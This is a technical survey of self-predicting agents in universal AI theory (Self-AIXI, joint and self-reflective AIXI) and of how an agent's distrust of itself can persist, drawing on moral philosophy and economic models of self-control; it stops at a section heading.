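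We used the shortfall of ζ here, and so does the proof of Theorem 16, which bounds V∗ − V^ζ along the histories that πS produces. But the theorem as worded applies the condition to πS, which is not enough. If the agent entered, πS would make the right move, because it would then be choosing that move rather than predicting it. The shortfall of πS is therefore 0.4 after staying and zero after entering. The largest shortfall follows the action the agent takes, so the condition holds with α = 0, yet the agent stays for ever and remains 0.4 short of the optimum. Theorem 16 is therefore false as worded. To repair it, we have to require that the self-model ζ be sensible about actions that πS does not take.

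This repaired condition is strong. If the shortfall after the agent's actual actions goes to zero, the expected shortfall after every alternative action must also go to zero. The self-model must therefore come to predict nearly optimal behaviour even after actions the agent never takes, which merging along the actual history cannot ensure.

### Performance in the true environment

Theorem 18 measures value by the agent's own belief ψ. In Theorem 21, Catt and colleagues consider rewards in the true environment, and show that the expected difference between what Self-AIXI will receive and what AIXI would receive from the same history goes to zero. This result also requires that Self-AIXI's experience make ψ accurate about what would happen if AIXI took over, even though AIXI might take actions that Self-AIXI has been avoiding.

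Neither theorem implies that Self-AIXI finds the best policy for the true environment. AIXI does not always find it either, since it can stop exploring too early. Catt and colleagues chose AIXI as the target because AIXI also fails stronger standards of optimality. They cite a result that agents which meet those standards die with certainty, because they keep trying everything and eventually try something fatal.

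For some classes of environments, a single way of learning leads to optimal behaviour in every member. AIXI then also learns to act optimally, a property called self-optimisation. Theorem 22 gives Self-AIXI the same property under the extra assumption that, after every history, behaving as the self-model ζ predicts is worth almost as much as following the successful learners. The result follows mostly from this assumption, because πS is always at least as good as ζ, so if ζ is nearly as good as the successful learners, πS is too. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they had not found interesting classes that satisfy all the assumptions together.

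### Experiments with an approximation

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment, based on an earlier approximation of AIXI by Joel Veness and others. The program predicts percepts with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many predictors that look back a limited number of steps. It estimates action-values with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and explores the promising ones further. When a simulation goes beyond the part of the search tree built so far, the program still needs a way to choose the remaining actions. The original program chooses them at random, while the self-modelling version uses a second context tree that predicts the agent's own actions.

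Each version ran once in each of five small environments for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. Both versions sometimes acted at random. The probability of a random action started at 20% and was multiplied by 0.999 at each step, giving about 200 random actions per run. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Environment | AIXI approximation | Self-modelling version |
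|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-modelling version did better in the first three environments, and Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the other two. They note that the original program can also reach optimal performance with more data and computing time, so the self-modelling version's advantage is that it learns faster.

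With only one run per environment, we cannot tell how far the results are due to chance. The experiment is also a weak test of the theorem, because both programs still search and the self-model only fills in the end of each simulation. The random actions also give the agent some experience of how it behaves after actions it would not have chosen, which the Self-AIXI of the theorem lacks.

### The two gaps

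Wyeth pointed out in 2025 that the proof requires πS to belong to the self-model's class of policies, but that the paper gives no example of such a class. Catt and colleagues had listed this among their limitations and suggested borrowing a method that works for environments. If the mixture ψ is not in the class of environments, we can add it with some weight and scale down the other weights. The new mixture then combines ψ with itself, so it is still ψ and now belongs to its own class.

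The same method puts ζ into the class of policies, but it does not work for πS. Adding πS changes ζ, which can change which action looks best, so the agent may then follow a different policy from the one we added. Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to prove that a suitable class exists.

Wyeth also objects that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". His example is a swimmer that stays on shore because it is not sure that, once in the water, it would swim rather than let itself drown. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that πS meets their condition except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth and colleagues, including Hutter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later noted that nobody had shown the condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

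Wyeth's criticism is slightly too strong, because the condition limits the ratio between shortfalls, not their size. A self-model with a shortfall of 0.4 after every action would satisfy it with α = 0. The proof then excludes this case, because with γ = 0.9 a constant shortfall of 0.4 requires a gain of at least 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.04 from one greedy step, whereas merging drives that gain to zero. Self-prediction can therefore correct a self-model that expects equally poor behaviour everywhere, but may not correct one that expects poor behaviour only after actions the agent avoids.

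The conjecture also seems to be wrong about where the exceptions occur. The agent that never enters the second stage lives in a very simple environment, and its prior over policies causes the problem. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) drop the off-policy condition and change the agent instead. Their version of Self-AIXI takes random actions at a fixed rate, so it eventually tries every action, but it comes only within some margin of optimal behaviour, and the size of that margin depends on the rate.

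## One belief about actions and percepts together, 2025

Self-AIXI predicts its own actions with one belief and the world with another, and begins by treating the two as independent. An agent could instead treat its history as a single sequence, a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 ..., and predict both actions and percepts with one belief ξ. This is probably the most direct way to model an agent that is part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that people usually assumed this idea would fail but had not proved it. They found that prediction can fail even in a very simple environment. Two months later, Wyeth avoided the failure by adding a reflective oracle, and his argument about self-trust is about the resulting agent.

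### Solomonoff induction on the whole history

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by mixing the outputs of all programs, giving a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. If a computable process generates the sequence, his forecasts converge to the true probabilities. AIXI uses a version in which the programs read the actions as input and print only percepts, so it has no beliefs about its own future actions.

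Joint AIXI, as Wyeth and Hutter call their variant, uses programs that print the whole history. It is still a sequential planner and takes from ξ only the probability of each percept after a history h and an action a. But the weights behind that forecast are different. If a hypothesis ν_i starts with weight w_i, its weight after h and a is

w_i · ν_i(h, a) / ξ(h, a).

The term ν_i(h, a) includes the probabilities that ν_i gave to the actions, so each action is now evidence about the world.

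Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, had already studied agents that reason this way. In one of their examples, a parasite attracts its hosts to cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose 10% of people have the parasite, and 90% of those people would pet the kitten, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the agent pets the kitten, the probability it assigns to having the parasite rises to 50%. If it leaves the kitten alone, that probability falls to about 1%. An agent that counts its action as evidence therefore leaves the kitten alone, even though petting it does not cause the infection.

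Everitt and colleagues consider this a mistake, but the same reasoning earns more money in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box and leave a second one, which holds a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is therefore evidence that it is full. They conclude that neither way of treating actions is the final answer, so a joint belief has drawbacks even when its forecasts are good.

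### How prediction can fail

Solomonoff's guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses generates the sequence. AIXI's actions break this requirement, because AIXI plans with a mixture that no program can compute. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume nothing about the actions and consider the worst case. Joint AIXI could still do well, since it only needs to forecast percepts well, and a program can produce the percepts when given the actions.

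A theorem in Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, rules this out. It concerns sequences in which every second bit copies the bit before it and the other bits are arbitrary. The copying pattern is easy to spot, but for some of these sequences, the probability that Solomonoff's mixture gives to the correct copy does not converge to 1.

This happens because some programs stop printing. The mixture's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence has ended. Lattimore and colleagues build a string that makes this remainder large. They choose a number n and start with an empty string. Whenever the mixture gives more than 2^−n to the string extended by some bit, they append the opposite bit. Each step rules out at least 2^−n of the probability, so the procedure must stop. When it does, neither extension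 has a probability above 2^−n.

But the string itself has a much higher probability. A short program can carry out the same procedure, print exactly this string, and then search forever for a next bit without finding one. This program needs little more than a description of n, which takes about 2·log2(n) bits. For n = 20, ignoring constants, the string has a probability of about 2^−8.6 and its two extensions together have at most 2^−19, so the mixture assigns a probability of less than one in a thousand to any bit following the string. Joining such strings for larger and larger n, and writing every bit twice, gives a sequence in which the mixture keeps failing to predict the repeated bits with confidence.

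Wyeth and Hutter turn the arbitrary bits into actions and the copies into rewards, so the environment gives reward 1 for action 1 and reward 0 for action 0. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's belief assigns the whole run of correct rewards a probability that falls to zero as the run gets longer. For example, if it gave the correct reward only 90% probability at 44 steps, the run's probability would be below 1%. AIXI's mixture always assigns the run at least the prior weight of this environment, however long the run is. AIXI's total loss in bits therefore stays below a fixed limit, while joint AIXI's can grow without limit.

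In practice the failure is milder than this suggests. The probability of the correct copy stays above some positive constant, so a forecaster who picks the more likely bit is eventually always right. But a planner's choices depend on the sizes of the probabilities. The missing probability contributes no reward, so an action looks worse than it is if the mixture assigns probability to the sequence ending after it.

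### The weaker positive result

Solomonoff's remedy was to divide the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities, so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this normalisation, the probability the joint belief gives to the correct percept converges to 1 in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes.

Lattimore and colleagues had proved this for bits by looking at the programs that get the pattern wrong. Cutting each one off at its first wrong bit leaves a program that prints a finite string and stops. Such programs make up a vanishing share of the total weight as the history grows, so the wrong bit's probability vanishes too. The proof gives no rate of convergence and does not cover environments that respond at random. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to these environments, though the question is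 open. AIXI's guarantee does cover the computable ones, so normalisation recovers only part of what the joint belief lost.

The paper also describes a mixture that avoids the problem. It turns each hypothesis about the whole history into an environment by keeping only its percept forecasts, then updates the weights on percepts alone. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so its total loss is bounded again. However, a hypothesis no longer gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well.

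None of this proves that joint AIXI acts badly. No program can compute the harmful action sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth kept the single belief but replaced ordinary programs with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. His agent, self-reflective AIXI, is a one-step planner and chooses by

πS(h) = the action a that maximises E_ξ[γ_t·r_t + γ_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + … | h, a],

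where γ_i is the weight of a reward at step i. Joint AIXI and the agents of Everitt and colleagues plan sequentially. Wyeth considers planning one step ahead more natural for an agent that is uncertain about its future actions.

Merging applies again because an oracle program can carry out πS, so the agent now belongs to its own class of hypotheses. If the environment is also an oracle program, the two combine into one program that generates the entire true history. The belief ξ gives that program some weight w, so the expected total loss on actions and percepts together is at most log2(1/w) bits. This also holds for random environments, and the oracle prevents the leak of probability that harmed joint AIXI's forecasts.

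The agent still learns about things other than itself from its actions. Wyeth expected this to matter when the agent plays against copies of itself, because its own move is then evidence about theirs. He had not studied such games, but suggested they would need a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle.

### One belief or two

With the oracle, it matters surprisingly little whether the agent has one belief or two. Let ψ be a mixture of all environments that oracle programs can produce, and ζ a mixture of all policies they can produce. Under the product ψζ, the probability of a history is the probability of its actions under ζ times the probability of its percepts under ψ. Wyeth compares this product with ξ in both directions.

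A single oracle program can draw actions from ζ and percepts from ψ. This program is one of the hypotheses in ξ, with some prior weight c, so for every history

ξ(h) ≥ c · ψζ(h).

For the other direction, we split ξ into its forecasts of percepts and its forecasts of actions. The percept forecasts form an environment that an oracle program can produce, so ψ includes it with some weight w(ξ). The action forecasts likewise form a policy, which ζ includes with some weight ω(ξ). Therefore ψ gives the percepts at least w(ξ) times the probability that ξ's percept forecasts give them, and ζ does the same for the actions with ω(ξ). Multiplying the two inequalities gives

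ψζ(h) ≥ w(ξ) · ω(ξ) · ξ(h).

Observation 1 is that ξ and ψζ agree up to a constant factor. If each of the three weights is 1/1024, the log loss of ξ over a history of any length exceeds that of ψζ by at most 10 bits, and the log loss of ψζ exceeds that of ξ by at most 20 bits. Without the oracle, the second bound fails. Ordinary programs can approximate the universal distribution from below, but in general they cannot do this for its separate forecasts of actions and percepts, so those forecasts need not belong to the classes used to define ψ and ζ.

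Either kind of agent can therefore learn what the other one assumes. In some hypotheses in ξ, one process chooses the actions and another produces percepts in response, as when a person plays a video game. If these hypotheses predict best, self-reflective AIXI comes to believe that its actions are its own. Conversely, a policy in ζ can depend on the percepts in any way that an oracle program can compute, including "follow πS except where radiation is high", so Self-AIXI can learn that the world sometimes controls its actions. It could also learn to leave the kitten alone, because ψ includes an environment where symptoms follow petting half the time.

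Wyeth describes the remaining difference as an inductive bias, meaning that the agents favour different hypotheses at the start. This bias can determine whether an agent trusts itself. If an agent with a joint belief gives its self-hypothesis a weight of 0.999, then with the constants above, Observation 1 guarantees only about a millionth of that weight under ψζ. An advantage of 20 bits is negligible over a long history, but it is larger than trust of degree 0.999, which amounts to less than 10 bits. The observation therefore does not show that the two agents start out trusting themselves equally, or that they choose the same actions.

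### The robot in the radioactive room

The main reason for an agent to predict its own actions is that something may interfere with them. Wyeth starts with a game from Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, in which an agent can take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take ten. Cracking it requires so much computation that the agent heats up, and the box destroys the prizes when it detects the heat. Soares argued that AIXI cannot handle this because it does not see itself as hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computing would learn from experience what makes the box destroy the prizes. The case is harder if overheating makes the agent do things it did not choose. Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler version, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits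 in its circuits.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 by working in a safe room. In the radioactive room, the right move earns 0.9 and a wrong one earns nothing. Radiation turns 70% of the robot's moves there into wrong ones, and the history records the moves it actually makes. Entering is therefore worth only 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

AIXI values entering at 0.9 because it assumes that it will make the right move. After a wrong move it receives nothing, as it would have predicted for that move, so its estimate for the right move does not change and it keeps going back. In Wyeth's words, for AIXI "deliberation crowds out prediction", which makes it the kind of agent Levi defended.

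Self-reflective AIXI treats the wrong moves as evidence about itself. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that it makes the right move in this room 99.9% of the time or that it does so 30% of the time, and starts with odds of 999 to 1 for the first. It enters, and the radiation causes a wrong move. This is 700 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1. Entering is still worth about 0.64, so the robot tries again. After another wrong move, the odds are about 490 to 1 for the second hypothesis and entering is worth about 0.27, so the robot returns to the safe room.

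The robot can keep trusting itself where radiation is low. The belief ξ includes programs in which the robot makes errors only when a radiation reading is high, and these predict the robot's record better than programs in which it is unreliable in general. Once these programs have gained enough weight, the robot can also avoid radioactive rooms it has never entered.

Wyeth and Hutter had earlier found another way for AIXI to handle such interference. At every step, their "hardened" AIXI works out which actions it would have chosen in the past and uses these in place of the ones it took. It then treats any interference as part of the environment, which it can learn. The two designs differ when something always swaps two actions, such as going left and going right. If going right is better, hardened AIXI can learn to choose left, while self-reflective AIXI keeps choosing right and going left,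 even after it has learned to predict this, because its rule ranks the actions it ends up taking. Wyeth defends this by arguing that a decision theory should say which action we want if we have control. That is reasonable for a theory of what to want, but a robot with crossed wires would do better with the hardened design.

### When every action keeps a fixed chance

Wyeth represents interference as a function f from the history and the chosen action to the probabilities of the action that actually occurs. The agent's real behaviour is f∘πS, its own rule followed by the interference. If πS, f and the environment are oracle programs, merging makes ξ's forecasts accurate along the actual history. Merging alone does not guarantee accurate forecasts of what would follow an action the agent almost never takes.

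He therefore also assumes that every action has at least some fixed chance κ of occurring, whatever the agent chooses. Under this assumption, Q_ξ(h, a) converges along the actual history to the true value of taking action a and then behaving as f∘πS. In the limit, πS picks an action whose value is arbitrarily close to the best possible, given how the agent will really behave afterwards, including its errors.

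The fixed chance limits how much conditioning can magnify an error. Suppose ξ's probability for any event is off by at most D. To forecast what follows action a, the agent divides by the probability of a, which is at least κ, so its forecast can be off by up to 2D/κ. If κ is 0.01 and D is 0.0001, the error is at most 0.02, and with κ fixed it goes to zero as D does. Everitt and colleagues required only that an agent's model never give an action probability zero. That does not control the error, because the action's probability could shrink along with D.

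In a more specific case, Wyeth assumes only two kinds of interference. Sometimes the agent has no control, so its choice makes no difference. At other times, there is a small uniform chance that it takes some other action instead, so the chosen action is still the most likely. He argues that πS then chooses the best action wherever its choice matters, taking its own errors into account. For example, it would keep away from a doorway if a slip could carry it into a room where it loses control.

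Wyeth calls these examples contrived and admits that he is "smuggling in a free exploration rate". The noise has the same effect as the random actions in Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI. It would eventually put the hesitant swimmer in the water, where it would find out that it swims. Wyeth's self-trust theorem is an attempt to do without the noise by giving the agent high initial confidence that it will keep following πS.

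## How distrust of oneself can last

An agent that never acts at random can distrust itself forever, even if the distrust is mistaken. Wyeth illustrates this with "sink or swim", an example he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to move from one island to another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. It swims well enough to cross easily, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

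Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. A sequential planner assumes that it will make the best choice in the water, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. A one-step planner has to predict what it will do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability p, it values jumping at p, so it jumps only if p is above 0.5 and stays if p is 0.4, for example.

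If the one-step planner jumped, it would then choose between swimming, worth 1, and sinking, worth 0. It would swim whatever it had predicted, and so learn that its forecast was wrong. But it never jumps, and staying on the shore is equally likely whether it would swim or sink, so p remains at 0.4 forever. If staying had been worth only 0.3, the same agent with the same doubts would have jumped and found out that it swims.

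The Self-AIXI proof rules this case out by assuming an off-policy condition. A high degree of self-trust does not necessarily prevent it, because p is a forecast of what happens after a jump that πS would not make.

Fear of the environment can have the same effect. Suppose the agent is certain that it would try to swim, but thinks there is a 60% chance that a current would drown it. Jumping is then worth 0.4 to a sequential planner too, so AIXI could stay on the shore for ever even if the sea is calm. Wyeth notes that any Bayesian agent that believes in inescapable traps faces this obstacle. He finds the swimmer's case more jarring, because its designer could have removed the doubt by making it plan sequentially. The agent's own decision rule also determines whether it would swim, but not whether there is a current.

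### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have long argued about a similar case. In "Oughts, Options and Actualism" (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which would be worse than declining.

Jennie Louise defines possibilism as judging an option by the best outcome it could have, and actualism as judging it by the outcome it would actually have. A possibilist therefore tells the Professor to accept, and an actualist tells him to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the dispute is about which acts count as relevant options for an agent. A sequential planner treats "accept and write" as one option, as the possibilist does.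 A one-step planner can only choose whether to accept, and has to predict whether it will then write.

Actualism seems to give the Professor contradictory advice. He ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write the review, because doing both is the best option open to him. Jackson and Pargetter, as quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, he would no longer have that reason to decline.

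The Professor's low opinion of himself is correct, however, while the swimmer's is wrong. A possibilist would tell the swimmer to jump, and so would an actualist who knew that it would swim. The swimmer stays because it relies on its own estimate of the probability that it would swim, which is too low. A later proposal, *Probabilism*, comes closer to the swimmer's situation. It offers a solution for people who think that freedom requires an open future, in which there may be no settled fact about what the Professor would do. But philosophers in this dispute are concerned with what an agent ought to do, and say little about how it could find out that it had misjudged itself. Economists have studied that problem in models of self-control.

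### Willpower that nobody tests

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, model a person who does not know how strong his will is. The model has two periods, each with a morning and an afternoon. In the morning, he either gives in to a temptation or tries to resist it. If he tries, he faces a craving in the afternoon and either perseveres or gives up. He finds out how strong his will is only by experiencing the craving, and later he cannot remember how strong the craving felt. He therefore has to judge his willpower from what he remembers doing.

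Suppose that giving in at once is worth 1, trying and then giving up is worth 1.2, and persevering is worth 2 after subtracting the discomfort. Trying is better than giving in, even for someone certain to fail. But in the morning the immediate pleasure is so tempting that giving in feels worth 1.5. In the second period, a strong-willed person would persevere and a weak-willed one would give up. If someone thinks he is strong-willed with probability ρ, trying is worth 2ρ + 1.2(1−ρ) to him, so he tries only if ρ is above 0.375.

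The threshold is lower in the first period, but a person whose confidence is below it does not try then either. He begins the second period with no new evidence and the same low confidence, so he again does not try, and never finds out if he is strong-willed. Unlike the swimmer, he would have reason to doubt himself even if he could predict his own behaviour perfectly, because his preferences change when temptation is near, whereas πS pursues the same reward throughout.

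Doubt about oneself can also improve behaviour. If a weak-willed person in this model starts with enough confidence to try, he may persevere in the first period to avoid remembering a lapse. That memory would lower his confidence, and he would then give in at once in the second period instead of at least trying. Higher initial confidence makes him more likely to resist. A one-step planner can have a similar incentive, because it treats its present action as evidence about its later ones.

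Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that supports this mechanism. Each participant preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum when both were ten days further off. The experimenters then told them that they would face the same choice four more times over the next 40 days and could choose differently each time. In the group told only this, one third of participants switched to the larger, later sum. In another group, the experimenters also suggested that the present choice was the best indication of future ones, and 46% switched, although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The participants seem to have treated their choice as a forecast of later choices, but the experiment did not test whether they were uncertain about their willpower.

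In the model, a child whose strict parents force it to persevere in the first period learns nothing about its own willpower, so its confidence doesn't change. A child who would otherwise have tried, succeeded and gained confidence may then not even try in the second period. When resisting temptation is harder on some days than others, a strong-willed person may also persevere on days when giving up would be better, because he is afraid of looking weak to himself. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain compulsive behaviour such as workaholism, and find that such behaviour is more likely when confidence is low.

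### When learning about oneself becomes complete

The person in that model has only two periods to learn. Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, shows that distrust can last even with unlimited attempts. His model splits a person into a Planner, who looks ahead, and a Doer, who acts on impulse. In each round, the Planner either commits to an activity such as exercise or leaves the choice to the Doer. Commitment guarantees the activity, but the person then can't skip it on a day when it is unusually burdensome.

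Suppose exercise has a benefit of 0.75 and a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the Doer sees the cost before choosing. A strong Doer exercises whenever the cost is below 0.75, as the Planner would wish. A weak Doer gives the benefit half its proper weight and exercises only when the cost is below 0.375. Committing to exercise is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 per round on average. Leaving the choice to a strong Doer is worth about 0.281, and leaving it to a weak one about 0.211. If the Planner cares only about the current round, he leaves the choice open if he puts the probability that the Doer is strong above 5/9 (about 56%). A Planner who cares about later rounds accepts a lower probability, because he may learn something useful by leaving the choice open.

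In the simplest version of the model, the Planner sees whether the Doer exercised, but not the cost of exercising. A strong Doer exercises in 75% of rounds and a weak one in 37.5%, so each completed session doubles the odds that the Doer is strong, and each missed session multiplies them by 0.25/0.625 = 0.4. Starting from odds of 4 to 1, two missed sessions lower them to 0.64 to 1, a probability of 39%. A Planner who cares only about the current round then commits. Commitment overrides the Doer, so the Planner learns nothing more and commits in every later round too. A strong Doer has a one in sixteen chance of missing the first two sessions, and would have been right to miss both, because the cost of exercising on those days exceeded the benefit.

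A more patient Planner tolerates more missed sessions. But Ali proves that, unless he is perfectly patient, he commits for ever once his confidence falls below some threshold. If the Doer is weak, the Planner is certain to commit eventually, as he should. If the Doer is strong and the Planner starts above the threshold, he may learn the truth or give up too early, each with positive probability. Too much confidence cannot last, because a confident Planner leaves the choice to the Doer and keeps receiving evidence, but too little can, because a Planner who commits stops receiving it.

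Ali also found a condition, which he calls full commitment distinguishability, under which the Planner always learns enough. It concerns pairs of Doers, A and B, where a fully informed Planner would bind A completely but leave B some choice. For essentially every such pair, there must be an arrangement under which A always does what the Planner wants but B sometimes does not. The Planner can then bind the Doers who need it and still learn whether he is dealing with a better one.

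The condition holds automatically if a fully informed Planner would never bind any Doer completely, and a bond can bring this about. In the exercise example, the Planner pays a deposit of about 0.281 and receives a prize of 0.375 whenever the Doer exercises. The prize makes a weak Doer exercise whenever the cost is below 0.75, as the Planner wants, and on average it repays the deposit. A round with a weak Doer is then worth about 0.281, more than the 0.25 from commitment, so even a Planner who is nearly certain that the Doer is weak has no reason to take the choice away. He also keeps learning, because with this bond a strong Doer never misses a session, while a weak one misses a quarter of them.

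When the condition holds, the Planner eventually does as well as if he had known the Doer's type from the start. This is true however patient he is and however pessimistic he was at first, as long as he had not ruled out any type. When the condition does not hold, in the cases Ali analyses, some starting beliefs make learning fail at any level of patience short of perfect, although the loss disappears as patience approaches that limit. Ali shows that the condition holds in a standard model of saving, where people can lock some of their wealth into assets that are hard to sell. But having more ways to commit does not always help. In one of his examples, adding a mild incentive makes the condition fail, because the Planner would now leave some choice to the strongest Doers, and every arrangement that fully binds the middling Doers also binds the strongest.

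A safer experiment would also help the swimmer. Suppose a lifeguard pulls it out if it sinks, so that sinking is worth 0.45 instead of 0. Jumping is then worth p + 0.45(1−p), which exceeds 0.5 whenever p is above about 0.09. The agent's p is 0.4, so it jumps. It still prefers swimming to sinking, so it swims. This gives it evidence that it would also swim without a lifeguard, unless its self-model treats the two situations as unrelated. If a rescuer carried it across instead, it would gain no such evidence, just as the child gains none from being forced to persevere.

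The swimmer's beliefs are like those in a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Ali takes from Fudenberg and Levine (1993). In such an equilibrium, each player acts on beliefs that fit everything he observes but may be wrong about what would happen if he acted differently. When Ali's condition holds, this can keep the Planner from the best outcome only if his beliefs rule out the true type of Doer entirely. The swimmer can still stay on the shore even if it gives some probability to the truth about itself, because it has no safe way to test what it would do in the water.

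### Overconfidence that survives the evidence

Ali's Planner eventually loses any overconfidence because he is willing to believe that the Doer is weak. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, study a person who never revises a flattering view of his own motives. He remembers his actions but forgets their circumstances. When his behaviour surprises him, he changes his beliefs about the world instead.

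Suppose a student decides each week how many parties to attend. The right number is the average of two figures, one for how good this week's parties are and one for how good parties are in general. Both figures are 2 on average, so he should go to two parties in a typical week. Impatience makes him add one more, but he believes he is not impatient. At first he expects to attend two parties but attends three. He concludes that the figure for this week's parties must have been 4, since the average of 4 and 2 is 3.

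As this keeps happening, he raises his estimate of parties in general, which makes him attend still more. His estimate settles at 4. In a typical week, he then thinks the right number is 3, the average of 2 and 4, but his impatience leads him to attend four. He expects to attend four, so his behaviour no longer surprises him. An equally impatient student who knew about his impatience would attend only three. Because the first student explained away the extra party, he now attends two too many instead of one.

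Heidhues and colleagues call such a stable belief a self-observation equilibrium. They prove that the flattering view always makes the person worse off, by the standards he thinks he lives by, in problems like this one, where a better party this week and better parties in general are both reasons for the same change in behaviour. In other problems, the flattering view can help him. For example, someone who keeps putting off work may decide he must usually be very busy, conclude that today is quieter than most days, and get some work done.

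The student can predict his behaviour perfectly while misunderstanding the reasons for it, which Heidhues and colleagues call "apparent sophistication". The misunderstanding shows when circumstances change. If he moves to a new town, he will again underestimate how many parties he will attend, and he will overestimate how much a new incentive to stay at home would affect him. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this fits a study by Allcott and others (2022), in which experienced users of payday loans mispredicted their response to changed incentives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested for apparent sophistication directly. A self-predicting agent with a grain of truth could not be so committed to a wrong account of its motives, because its self-model would include the correct one. But accurate self-prediction in familiar situations would not show that it had found the correct account.

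### Successive selves that distrust each other

Distrust can also last when it is accurate. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a LessWrong post from the MATS research programme, treats an agent at different times as different players in a game. It draws on Bénabou and Tirole, and on a 2025 model by de Font Reaulx in which an agent's "night" self keeps the promises of its "day" self to build a reputation. In one of the post's informal examples, Dean wants to be hard-working but stays up late because he does not believe he would work hard the next day even if he rested. The late nights then keep him from working as well as he could.

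In the post's formal model, all the selves value the same stream of rewards, and each chooses its best action given what it expects its successors to do. They can still keep choosing a worse action than the best one available. Suppose each day's self can choose an action worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each day of delay. Every self takes the action worth 0.5 as long as all the earlier ones did, but if any self departs from this pattern, all later ones take the action worth 0. Keeping to the pattern is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, while taking the best action today is worth only 1, because all later rewards are then 0. Each self therefore keeps to the pattern and predicts its successors correctly, although they could have had 10 if all of them had taken the best action.

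The threat of punishment is the weak point, as noted in the post. After a departure, a self that expects nothing from its successors would still do better to take 1 today than 0. A one-step planner following πS chooses the best action after every history, so it would not carry out the punishment. It could still be deterred by falsely believing that it would, which would put it in the same position as the swimmer. One conjecture in the post is that a shared identity could let successive selves trust one another without predicting each other's reasoning, but the post contains no proof of this.

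### Sequence models that expect a weaker player

A similar self-distrust can arise when a machine-learning program learns to predict the actions of many players and then acts on those predictions. The program may then choose its actions as if a less capable player were going to make its later choices. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this problem predictor-policy incoherence in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*.

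They demonstrate it with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart in the first round gives a one-half chance of winning, whatever the player chooses later. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is therefore to choose a diamond every time.

Suppose a program has learned from players who choose cards at random. After a first diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. After a first heart, the player wins with probability 1/2. A third of winning games therefore begin with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. To make the program play, we ask it to predict what a winning player would do, so it chooses a diamond first only a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because it also chooses diamonds in the next two rounds, the only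 continuation that fits a winning game. The 1/4 chance of winning after a first diamond is thus correct for the random players but wrong for the program itself, and more data from those players would not correct the error.

Douglas and colleagues distinguish this from an older problem known as auto-suggestive delusion, in which a program draws false conclusions about the world from its own actions. Their example is a program that learns from expert stock traders but cannot see the information that guided them. When it buys a stock at random, it treats the purchase as evidence that the price will rise, because an expert's purchase would be such evidence.

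Retraining the program on its own games remedies both problems. In the card game, a first diamond now always leads to a win, while a first heart still wins half the time. When the retrained program again predicts a winning player, the odds of a first diamond have doubled from 1:2 to 1:1. A second round raises them to 2:1, and ten rounds raise them to 512:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in the limit. They also trained small models called Decision Transformers on simple games and found that retraining reduced both problems.

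This remedy depends on the program sampling from its predictions, so that it sometimes plays the diamond it underrates and gets the evidence it needs. A program that always chose the card with the higher estimated chance of winning would play a heart first in every game, because it estimates 1/2 for a heart and 1/4 for a diamond. Its games would never show what it does after a diamond, so retraining on them could not correct its forecast.

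## Does near-certain self-trust make an agent near-optimal? The theorem of July 2025 and its error

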